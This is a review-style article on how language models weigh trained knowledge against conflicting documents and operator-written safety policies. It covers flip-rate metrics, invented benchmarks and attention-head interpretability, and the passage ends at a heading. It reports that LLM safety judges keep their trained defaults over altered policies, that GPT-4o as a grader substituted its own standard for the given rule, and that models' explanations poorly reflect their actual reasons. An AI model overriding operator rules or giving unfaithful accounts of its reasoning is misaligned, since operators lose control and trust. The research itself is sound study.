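# Memory-Context Conflict and Policy Steerability in Language Models

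## What it means for a model to be at odds with a document or a rule

A memory-context conflict occurs when text given to a language model contradicts something the model learned in training. Policy steerability, a related property, is how far a model's decisions change in the right direction when someone changes the written rules for its task. Research on memory-context conflict began in question answering, where systems look up passages and answer from them. Work on steerability is newer and comes mostly from content moderation and safety testing.

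Suppose a user types "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer Warsaw, from its training, or London, from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts like this about 218 countries, and on average they gave the learned capital about 30% of the time. Now suppose a service's safety policy counts any mention of alcohol as unsafe, and a user asks for help choosing a wine. A model checking the request would normally pass it, but under this policy the correct label is "unsafe". *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), which gives a similar example, tested 13 models on altered safety policies and found that most kept applying the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training.

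### Where memory, defaults and context come from

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of web text. It predicts each next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-as-Prompt* that the model learns to associate words with their usual surroundings this way. If enough of the text names Warsaw as Poland's capital, the model can supply the name without being given it. The knowledge stored in this way is called parametric knowledge, or memory.

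In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad responses, so that it answers questions, declines some requests and separates harmful material from harmless. This produces the trained default, the judgement or behaviour a model shows when nobody has supplied a policy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses almost the same definition: how the model "behaves absent other instructions". The two training stages overlap in what they teach, since post-training can also teach facts and web text is full of opinions about what is harmful.

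Context is all the text a model receives when it runs, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and often documents. In retrieval augmentation, a search component adds passages relevant to the question to the context, so the model can use material newer or more specialised than its training data. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, which is why Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, regard some conflict as inevitable in such systems.

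Instructions also arrive through the context. An operator is the business or person who deploys a model, as distinct from the developer who trained it and the users who talk to it. Operators usually write a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation and sets its terms. Anthropic lets operators change Claude's defaults within limits, for instance by asking for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing product.

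Written policies matter most where a model's whole job is to apply them. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or classifies texts according to instructions. Developers rely on such judges because safety tests produce far more text than people could read. A guardrail model checks the inputs or outputs of a live product and allows or blocks them. Under the older method that Palla and colleagues describe, annotators labelled examples according to a guideline and engineers trained a model on the labels, so changing the guideline meant new labels and new training. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) instead built guardrails that take a user's own policy as text. The advantage, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SafePyramid*, is that an organisation could change what its guardrail blocks by editing a document, but this works only if the guardrail's verdicts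 depend on that document.

### Neighbouring problems

Two retrieved documents can also contradict each other, rather than the model's memory. Xu and colleagues call this inter-context conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) collects 5,781 such cases and reports that models consistently favour whichever evidence comes earlier. The equivalent in a policy would be two clauses that conflict.

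A model's memory can also be inconsistent with itself. Training texts disagree, particularly about disputed facts or facts that change over time, so a model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) separates this intra-memory conflict from memory-context conflict, partly because added context gives some control over the latter.

Other errors involve no conflict. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an exhibit, while another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause may well answer that the distributor must report unauthorised use of a similar name that isn't in the exhibit. That answer is wrong under the contract, but nothing in the model's context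 contradicted it. By the same reasoning, a judge that never received the alcohol rule has not failed to follow it.

Memory-context conflict may also be less common in practice than in the laboratory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that passages retrieved for real claims seldom contain the direct contradictions that researchers build into synthetic tests. But an operator who writes an unusual policy creates the conflict on purpose.

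### Claims and stipulations

A document makes claims about the world, and those claims can be false. Xu and colleagues trace memory-context conflict to two main causes. The model's knowledge may be out of date, in which case the document is right, or someone may have planted misinformation in the document, in which case the model's memory is right. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before the final should accept a text that reports the result, but not one that invents a score.

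The right answer also depends on the task, as Sun, Bai and Dredze argue in *Task Matters*. Someone who asks for a summary of a passage wants its contents, including any errors, while someone checking facts wants to know what is true. The Poland prompt gives no source or purpose, so a model that answers "Warsaw" has not obviously done anything wrong.

A stipulation, by contrast, sets what a term means. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, includes a task by Xudong Shen that opens with "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The correct answer is 4, because the opening sentence defines the symbol for that exercise, as the contract defines "Trademarks", and makes no claim about circles. The alcohol policy likewise defines which requests are labeled "unsafe" on one service, without claiming that wine harms anyone.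 A person who thinks the rule is silly can still apply it correctly. The model's memory contains no competing evidence about what the label should be.

Models have become much better at bare redefinitions. In 2023, more than half of the model families on Shen's task scored at or below chance at their largest size. Wu and Xiao ran 1,244 redefinition items from the same source on recent models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an instruction that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of the instructed word from 0% to 59% in a sentence about what a cat chased. If a strong model can treat π as 462, its difficulty in treating wine as unsafe needs further explanation. Part of the explanation may be that the judges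 Alloula and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, predate GPT-6-astra.

The distinction between a claim and a stipulation is less clear when a rule governs a model's conduct as well as the labels it assigns. A model may have grounds to decline an operator's rule, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information rather than as commands. Developers call such a ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy. The distinction is clearer when a model only classifies content under a stated policy, and most measurements of steerability use that task.

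### Measuring the two failures

For facts, the standard measure goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, and asked again. In one example the United States declares war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. If $p_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

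$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives 30 original answers, 50 substitutes and 20 replies that match neither, the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. This excludes the 20 other replies, although it is also a problem if a model gives neither answer when a passage contradicts its memory.

A low ratio can make a model look better than it is. Fouilhé and colleagues tested what their models could recall without a contradicting statement, and found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, both from older open families, could not name the author of any book in the test. Those models followed the text because they had no remembered answer that conflicted with it.

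For policies, Alloula and colleagues count flips. Write $f(x \mid s)$ for a model's verdict on request $x$ under policy $s$. Over $N$ requests,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of requests with } f(x \mid s') \neq f(x \mid s)}{N}$$

where $s'$ is the changed policy. Beside it they report accuracy against the active policy, the share of verdicts that match the labels the policy now in force requires. One of their altered policies made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive category unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average when the new policies called for more than 15%, and accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

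A made-up example with ten requests shows why neither number is enough alone. Three models each agree with a conventional policy on all ten requests. The operator then adds a rule that any mention of alcohol is unsafe.

| Request | Conventional label | Label under the alcohol rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which wine goes with lamb? | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
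| What goes into a negroni? | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| How long should a single malt age? | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Do wine gums contain gelatine? | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| How do I make a root beer float? | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| When is the next train to Lyon? | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| How do I mend a puncture? | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
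| Translate this birthday card. | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Write a threat to my neighbour. | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Flip rate** | | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| **Accuracy under the alcohol rule** | | | 100% | 60% | 70% |

Model A applies the rule. Model B reacts to the words "wine" and "beer", so its flip rate is exactly right, but it flips two requests it shouldn't. Model C ignores the rule and still beats Model B on accuracy, because seven of the ten labels never changed. Only the three requests whose labels did change separate the models cleanly, with A getting three right, B one and C none. Researchers who count only such cases call the result an override success rate.

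Before the operator added the rule, all three models had perfect scores. A model's agreement with a conventional policy therefore cannot show that it used the policy. When Alloula and colleagues removed their ordinary safety policy from the prompt, the judges' accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rule that an unsafe text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The guardrail DynaGuard-8B, which had the highest ordinary accuracy of the models they compared, switched in 36%.

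Pairing the same item with opposite policies guards against this. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model the same image under a policy that permits it and another that blocks it, and give credit only if the model judges it correctly under both. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had a paired score of 2.4 but scored 61.0 out of 100 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of flagged images that break the policy with the share of violations the model catches. Such a gap can arise because a model that blocks everything gets no pair right, yet earns an F1 of about 67 if half the images break the policy.

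Finally, some flips are noise. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts change by chance, and subtracted that rate from their results. Even after the subtraction, rewording a policy without altering its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts. The judges did rather well at changing verdicts in the right direction. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, which would be unlikely if the judges ignored the policy. But Weng and colleagues deliberately oversampled ambiguous cases, where a small change of threshold can flip a verdict, and loosening a standard is a smaller change for a model than reversing its judgement on a whole category.

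The wine verdict and the Warsaw answer thus look alike from the outside. In both, training favors one output, the context favors another, and the model produces the one training favors. This leaves open whether failing to apply a policy is a case of memory-context conflict.

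## When models follow a contradicting document and when they keep their own answer

Whether an ignored policy is a memory-context conflict depends partly on how models behave in such conflicts, and early studies seemed to disagree about this. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often kept their memorised answers when given a passage altered to contradict them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models accepted most of the contradictions they read. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept 47% of their answers in the earlier study and followed 96% of the documents in the later one.

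Neither number is a typical rate. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept up to 20% of their original answers after training on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA, which asks about news articles. In the later study, ChatGPT's rate was about 96%, but the eight models ranged from 84% to 98% on the same questions. The two studies' results still differ, and much of the gap comes from how the two groups made their documents.

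### Altered passages and new ones

Longpre and colleagues worked mainly with T5, an older open model from Google that they trained further on question answering. Their program replaced only the answer's name in each passage, so the rest still fitted the original answer. For example, one altered passage describes the fashion designer Mary Quant, instead of Saint Peter, as guarding the gates of heaven and keeping the keys to the kingdom.

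T5's memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio also rose with model size. On training-set questions, it went from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Many other replies matched neither the passage nor the memorised answer. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", T5 answered "the oiled bird".

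Xie and colleagues suspected that the swapped names gave the game away. In their example, a sentence describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is where everything else in the sentence points. They therefore built their conflicts differently:

1. They asked each model a question without any document and recorded its answer, along with a passage of background that the model wrote to support it.
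2. They picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a new passage in its favour.
3. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checked that each passage supported its answer.
4. They showed each model its own background passage and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since it evidently had no firm answer to begin with.

The model then chose between its own answer, the contradicting one and "uncertain". Models that had often kept their answers when names were swapped usually gave them up when shown the new passages. Given two contradicting passages and no supporting one, ChatGPT kept 3.7% of its answers, GPT-4 kept 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 kept 15.8%. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases where a model kept its answer. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model.

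The new passages differ from the altered ones in more than coherence. One of them claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of France. It cites the French government's website, adds that the royal palace is there, and then restates the claim. Any of these features could have led the models to follow the passage. Results from Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that coherence helps, but that repetition alone can have much of the same effect. When they replaced a one-sentence contradiction with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), all 31 of their models followed the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. But stating the bare sentence twice was enough to make every Pythia model follow the context between 85% and 97% of the time. For the larger Pythia models, even an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, placed between the claim and the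 question, had a similar effect, raising Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points.

Assertive wording may also make models more likely to follow a document. Jeripity Venkata reports that Du and colleagues (2024) found this effect, but that later work found almost no such relation in real documents.

### One source or two

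Xie and colleagues also gave models two passages at once, one supporting their answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT kept its answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%. When a second contradicting passage was added, GPT-4 still kept its answer in half the cases. They call this confirmation bias, but it can depend heavily on the order of the passages. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, kept 33% of its answers when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

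Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) argues that researchers had been comparing different situations without noticing. If a model is given a single document and nothing else elicits its own answer, the quality of the document should matter most. If the model's answer is also in the context, the outcome should depend on how well the model learned the fact. If the task states which source to use, that instruction should outweigh the other factors.

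The test of this idea used 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia's companion database Wikidata, such as who directed a film. Each question came with one sentence giving a false answer of the right kind, such as another director. Five models answered with no document, then with the false sentence alone, then in two set-ups that included their earlier answer. One opened the prompt with "You said" and the answer. The other presented the answer as the model's previous reply in a conversation, before the user introduced the false sentence. A last run, on 100 questions, told the models which source to use. The study took 9,970 calls. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer.

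| Model | False sentence alone | After "You said ..." | After its own earlier reply | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
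| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

A single unsupported sentence was nearly always enough, except for Llama. The rebuilt conversation made most models less willing to switch, DeepSeek most of all. But a quarter of DeepSeek's replies there matched neither answer, so it kept its own only about a fifth of the time. (The last two columns appear to leave out such replies.)

In the rebuilt conversation, it also mattered how well known the subject was. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into thirds by monthly Wikipedia page views, a stand-in for how often the training text mentioned the subject. Claude adopted the false answer for 95% of the most obscure third and 72% of the best known. For Llama the figures were 85% and 54%, while Gemini hardly changed. When the false sentence stood alone, popularity made little difference except in Llama. A logistic regression, which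 estimates how a probability changes with some quantity, describes the effect as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\log(v+1)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model adopts the false answer, $v$ is the number of page views and $\alpha$ is a constant. The estimates of $\beta$ ran from −0.38 to −0.50 across the five models. Each unit added to the logarithm therefore cut the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%. At a cut of 35%, odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% chance) would fall to about 5.9 to 1, or 85%. How often editors had revised the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of whether sources agree about it, made no difference. Most of these facts never change, however, and it might matter more for facts that do.

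These results should be read with caution, mainly because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so their own answers were often wrong guesses. After the "You said" reminder, Llama adopted the false answer for 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but for 57% of those it had got right. The popularity effect may therefore largely reflect whether the model had learned the fact, which the regression did not control for. The rebuilt conversation also contained the words "New source disagrees", which the other prompts lacked, so some of the drop could come from telling the model that there was a dispute.

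The false answers also varied in quality because a program drew them at random. One named an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad* to John Farrow, a director who died decades before it aired. Leaving out all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence weakened the popularity effect but did not remove it. The scoring program looked for matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname. The study never compared a coherent passage with an incoherent one, so its explanation of the gap between 47% and 96% still depends on evidence from the older experiments.

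### Size, popularity and wording across 31 models

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues published a replication of a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, who had used small models, one prompt and one kind of fact. The replication covers six kinds of fact, from capitals to company founders. In all six, larger models tended to give more memorised answers. The rank correlation between model size and memorised answers ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly.

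That agrees with what Longpre and colleagues saw in T5, but larger models also have more memorised answers to give. Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall without a contradiction, using plain sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". Across all six kinds of fact, recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest. Capitals make a fairer test, because every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them. The correlation with size was weaker for capitals, at 0.48, and was only 0.14 among the post-trained versions of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

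The popularity effect appeared in 17 of the 31 models, which gave the memorised capital more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the effect was close to zero. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts thoroughly, so that frequency stops mattering. They also suggest that general word frequencies may be a poor guide to what was in Qwen3's training data.

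Post-training had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. It lowered the share by about 13 points on average in Qwen3, but in Mistral's Ministral family, the share was about 21 points higher in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model. On questions about who wrote a book, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 in the Ministral model of the same size. These results don't support a general rule that training a model to follow instructions also makes it defer to documents.

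The wording of the prompt had the largest effect in the study. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time when the prompt used question-and-answer form, but 95% of the time when it ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of". Perhaps "of course" signals that the expected answer is common knowledge, but the study doesn't establish why some phrasings have this effect. In the older GPT-2 models, the largest swing was about 16 points. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the swings in an ordinary conversation may be different. Even so, a single figure for how often a model keeps its memorised answer seems to mean little if a few words can move it from 0% to 95%.

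### When the task names the source

In the last two columns of the table above, the false sentence was identical and only the instruction changed. Claude went from always adopting the false answer to adopting it 7.6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved much the same way, so their usual deference to the document isn't caused by an inability to recall what they learned. DeepSeek and Llama followed the instruction to use their own knowledge much less reliably. The subject's popularity mattered here too, with Llama adopting the false answer for 56% of the most obscure subjects and 27% of the best known.

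Sun and colleagues set harder tasks and got less tidy results. They first looked for questions on which a model gave the same answer under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, for instance, a plausible rival is the pull of Mars's gravity and an absurd one is an alien dance party. The models had to do one of four things with the passage:

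- copy out the sentence that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- ignore the passage and answer from memory;
- report both the passage's answer and their own.

Contradictions made little difference to copying, but they lowered every model's scores on the other three tasks. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when answering from a passage that contradicted it absurdly than from one that agreed with it. When it had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible.

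This looks inconsistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that every model followed the document when told to, and that GPT-5.5 almost always ignored it when told to. The two studies tested different models, but the difference in material probably matters more. In Jeripity Venkata's test, a single sentence states the false answer word for word, so following the document is close to copying. Sun and colleagues' passages often require some inference. Their questions also come from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, so a plausible contradiction might well be right, which gives a model some reason to accept it. An instruction about which source to use seems to work well when the model can copy the answer, and less well when it has to reason from a premise that it learned was false.

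They also compared two ways of strengthening a passage. Adding an explanation of why it differed from the model's view helped models answer from the passage, but made them perform worse when they were supposed to answer from memory. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation helped about as much or more, and hurt performance on the memory task less.

In one of their smaller experiments, GPT-4o judged whether responses matched a reference answer. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was just "Yes". The response agreed, but it also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.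 It had been given a grading rule but applied another standard, much as a safety judge does when it ignores a policy. This is only one example, though, and a human grader might also have hesitated.

### Real documents

Most of these experiments use invented contradictions, and in many of them the model is right and the document wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions from six datasets without any document, kept the questions the models got wrong, and then supplied the real passage containing the correct answer. For example, when asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, one model on its own answered malaria, while the passage describes his nine months in bed with cholera.

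The models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant problem in practice. They tested Llama 2 and other models of its generation, but newer models accept a single bare sentence so readily that there is little reason to expect them to ignore documents more often.

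This conclusion is narrower than it sounds because Kortukov and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered wrongly. A model's wrong answers are mostly about things it learned poorly, and Llama 4 gave up its wrong answers far more readily than its correct ones. The selection therefore excluded well-learned facts, which a model is most likely to stick to when a document contradicts them. The result is a good guide for a company that wants a chatbot to use its internal records, but it is less useful to someone who wants a model to set aside something it learned thoroughly.

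The remaining failures were more frequent when the model's wrong answer also appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one passage names Coldplay as the headliner of a Super Bowl halftime show and mentions Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. To test whether the mention itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept from 0.4% to 12%. Blanking out the wrong answer in documents that already contained it lowered the share slightly. A mention can therefore make a model more likely to keep a memorised answer even when it provides no evidence for that answer. This may also explain some of the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues found, since their supporting passages necessarily mention the model's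 answer.

### Reasoning models and deprecated code

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might let them detect a conflict and handle it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models on 200 questions; three of the models also expose their internal reasoning. When told to answer only from a document containing a false answer, all eight adopted that answer at least 95% of the time, so reasoning did not prevent them from following the document.

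In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. One prompt introduced the contradicting document after the model had already answered, and the other told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The explanations for opposite answers were almost as similar as those for matching answers, with average scores of 0.784 and 0.817 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Claude listed the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both replies, but went along with the false claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other. The internal reasoning varied somewhat more than the explanations shown to users, mainly in Gemini. A model's account of why it did or didn't follow a document is therefore weak evidence of the actual cause.

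It is still unclear whether longer reasoning changes how often a model keeps its own answer. Fouilhé and colleagues tested three reasoning versions of Ministral, which gave slightly fewer memorised answers than their base models. But the researchers capped every reply at ten tokens, which left no room to reason.

The same conflict arises in programming, because software libraries change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters solve short Python problems. They then told each model that a function in its solution was deprecated (no longer recommended by its maintainers) and asked for a new solution. All three models mostly kept using the function. The two larger models switched more often than the smallest, although in the same study's tests on capital cities, larger models relied more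 on memory. Naming a replacement didn't solve the problem, and the 8-billion-parameter model was especially likely to use both the old function and the new one. The models switched least when the prompt declared a basic Python operator deprecated, which is very unlikely to happen.

Bae and colleagues invented the deprecations and used small models, so their rates are weak evidence about current coding assistants. But the case is instructive because a deprecation notice is partly a claim about the library and partly an implied rule that programmers should stop using the function, even though deprecated functions usually still work. A model could accept the notice as true and still use the function. It couldn't do the same with a document that contradicts its answer about a capital city, because accepting the claim and giving the new answer are the same act.

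### Patterns to look for in rules

If models ignore policies because of memory-context conflict, rules should show the same patterns as facts. The most telling pattern is that how well a model learned its original answer affects whether it follows a contradicting document. A policy that reverses a judgement the model makes firmly and consistently should therefore fail more often than an equally simple policy about a borderline matter. Researchers would first have to check what the model does without the policy, as Fouilhé and colleagues did with recall, because there is no conflict unless the model already has a default.

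Mentioning the old answer should also strengthen it. A policy that describes the usual standard before replacing it, or a prompt that includes the model's earlier verdicts, should work less well than one that states only the new rule. Repeating the rule should help. An instruction to use only the supplied policy should help a great deal where the policy gives the label directly, and less where the model has to work out how the rule applies. If judges that adopt almost any false sentence about a film director still keep their defaults when given a short, explicit rule and told to use only that rule, something other than ordinary memory is probably involved.

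Each of these tests needs several versions of both the factual prompt and the policy prompt. If a phrase can move a factual answer by 95 points, comparing only one of each may mostly measure phrasing.

Finally, researchers need to look at which wrong answer a model gives. In the real-document study, Llama 2 7B kept its old answer in fewer than 2% of cases on average, but in 21% it dropped the old answer and gave a different wrong one. Memory does not easily explain these different wrong answers, but misreading the passage might. A judge that labels responses only as "safe" or "unsafe" hides this distinction, because a model can get the same label whether it misreads a rule or its default behavior overrides the rule.

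## How the network chooses between memory and context

Counting answers shows which source a model followed, but not how the network produced the answer. To study that, researchers run models with public weights on short prompts that contradict what the models memorized, and record or change the numbers that pass between layers. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". If ignoring a policy is the same kind of failure as ignoring the context in this prompt, both should involve the same parts of the network.

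### From the prompt to an answer

A language model splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in OpenAI's older model GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds two contributions to a token's vector:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, and $m^{\ell}$ comes from its feed-forward part. An attention head moves information between tokens by adding a weighted mixture of earlier tokens' contents to the current one. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, and many researchers regard it as the main store of facts. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a vector for each vocabulary entry. Each comparison gives a score called a logit, and a higher logit means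 a more probable next token.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, set the output of one part of GPT-2 XL at a time to zero, or blocked attention between particular tokens, and measured how the answer's probability changed. They describe three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers add stored information to the tokens, so the vector for "Poland" comes to carry facts about Poland. Zeroing these layers changed the prediction a great deal, while zeroing the late ones changed it little or not at all.
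2. Attention heads bring the question to the final token, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("Poland").
3. In the middle and late layers, attention heads bring in the two candidate answers. In prompts where the model gave the memorised capital, blocking attention to the false city made that capital more probable. Blocking attention to the country's name in the first sentence made it less probable.

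The network thus seems to copy "London" from where it appears in the prompt, while "Warsaw" comes from information that earlier layers added to "Poland". Both candidates reach the final token.

When Jin and colleagues added a true sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. But it now copied the answer from that sentence instead of drawing it from the country's vector. This may explain why a model is more likely to keep its old answer when a document happens to mention it, since attention heads can then copy it.

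Attention heads can recall facts, as feed-forward layers do. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that passes a country's name to the final token. The head's weights also map some countries to their capitals, even when its input is the country's initial vector, before any layer has added to it. Another head can't do this and mainly amplifies whichever answer already scores highest.

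### The logit lens and causal intervention

The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the model's last step to it, the comparison with the vocabulary. This gives the words that the model would favor if it stopped at that layer. Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to individual heads. If $o_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the final token, and $u$ is a word's vocabulary vector, then the head's direct contribution is

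$$d_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}})$$

A head with a positive $d_h$ raises the odds of Warsaw over London. If we ignore a final rescaling step, a head with $d_h = 1.5$ multiplies those odds by about 4.5.

The method only captures direct effects, so a head that matters a great deal because it changes where later heads attend could still score close to zero. The logit lens also assumes that vectors in the middle of the network represent words the same way as those at the end, and *Where Knowledge Collides* warns that this assumption is less reliable in early layers.

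In a causal intervention, researchers change a component's output while the model runs. They may set it to zero, multiply it by some factor, or replace it with an output saved from another prompt (activation patching). If changing one head's output changes the answer from "London" to "Warsaw", that head affects the answer to that prompt. It may have a different effect on other prompts, and the model may have other routes to the same answer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can still add numbers with one of its addition circuits disabled. Zeroing a component can also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the conflict.

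### Separate heads for memory and context

Yu and colleagues computed this contribution for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using 100 prompts on which the model gave the memorised capital and 100 on which it gave the false one. They identified "memory heads", which consistently favoured the memorised answer, and "in-context heads", which consistently favoured the answer in the prompt.

They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reverses and slightly shrinks its contribution. Across all 62,992 combinations of a country and a false capital, the model now gave the false capital 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%. Making the model give more memorised answers was harder. The head's weights suggest that it promotes geographical words in particular, so "memory head" may be too broad a name.

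Jin and colleagues found similar groups of heads in eight models. Removing the context heads raised the average share of answers that gave the memorised capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing the memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The heads they identified with questions about capitals also worked for questions about official languages.

These results suggest that some heads carry information from memory, others carry information from the context, and the model's answer depends on which group contributes more. But both studies relied mainly on one kind of conflict, a short false statement.

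### Heads that change roles

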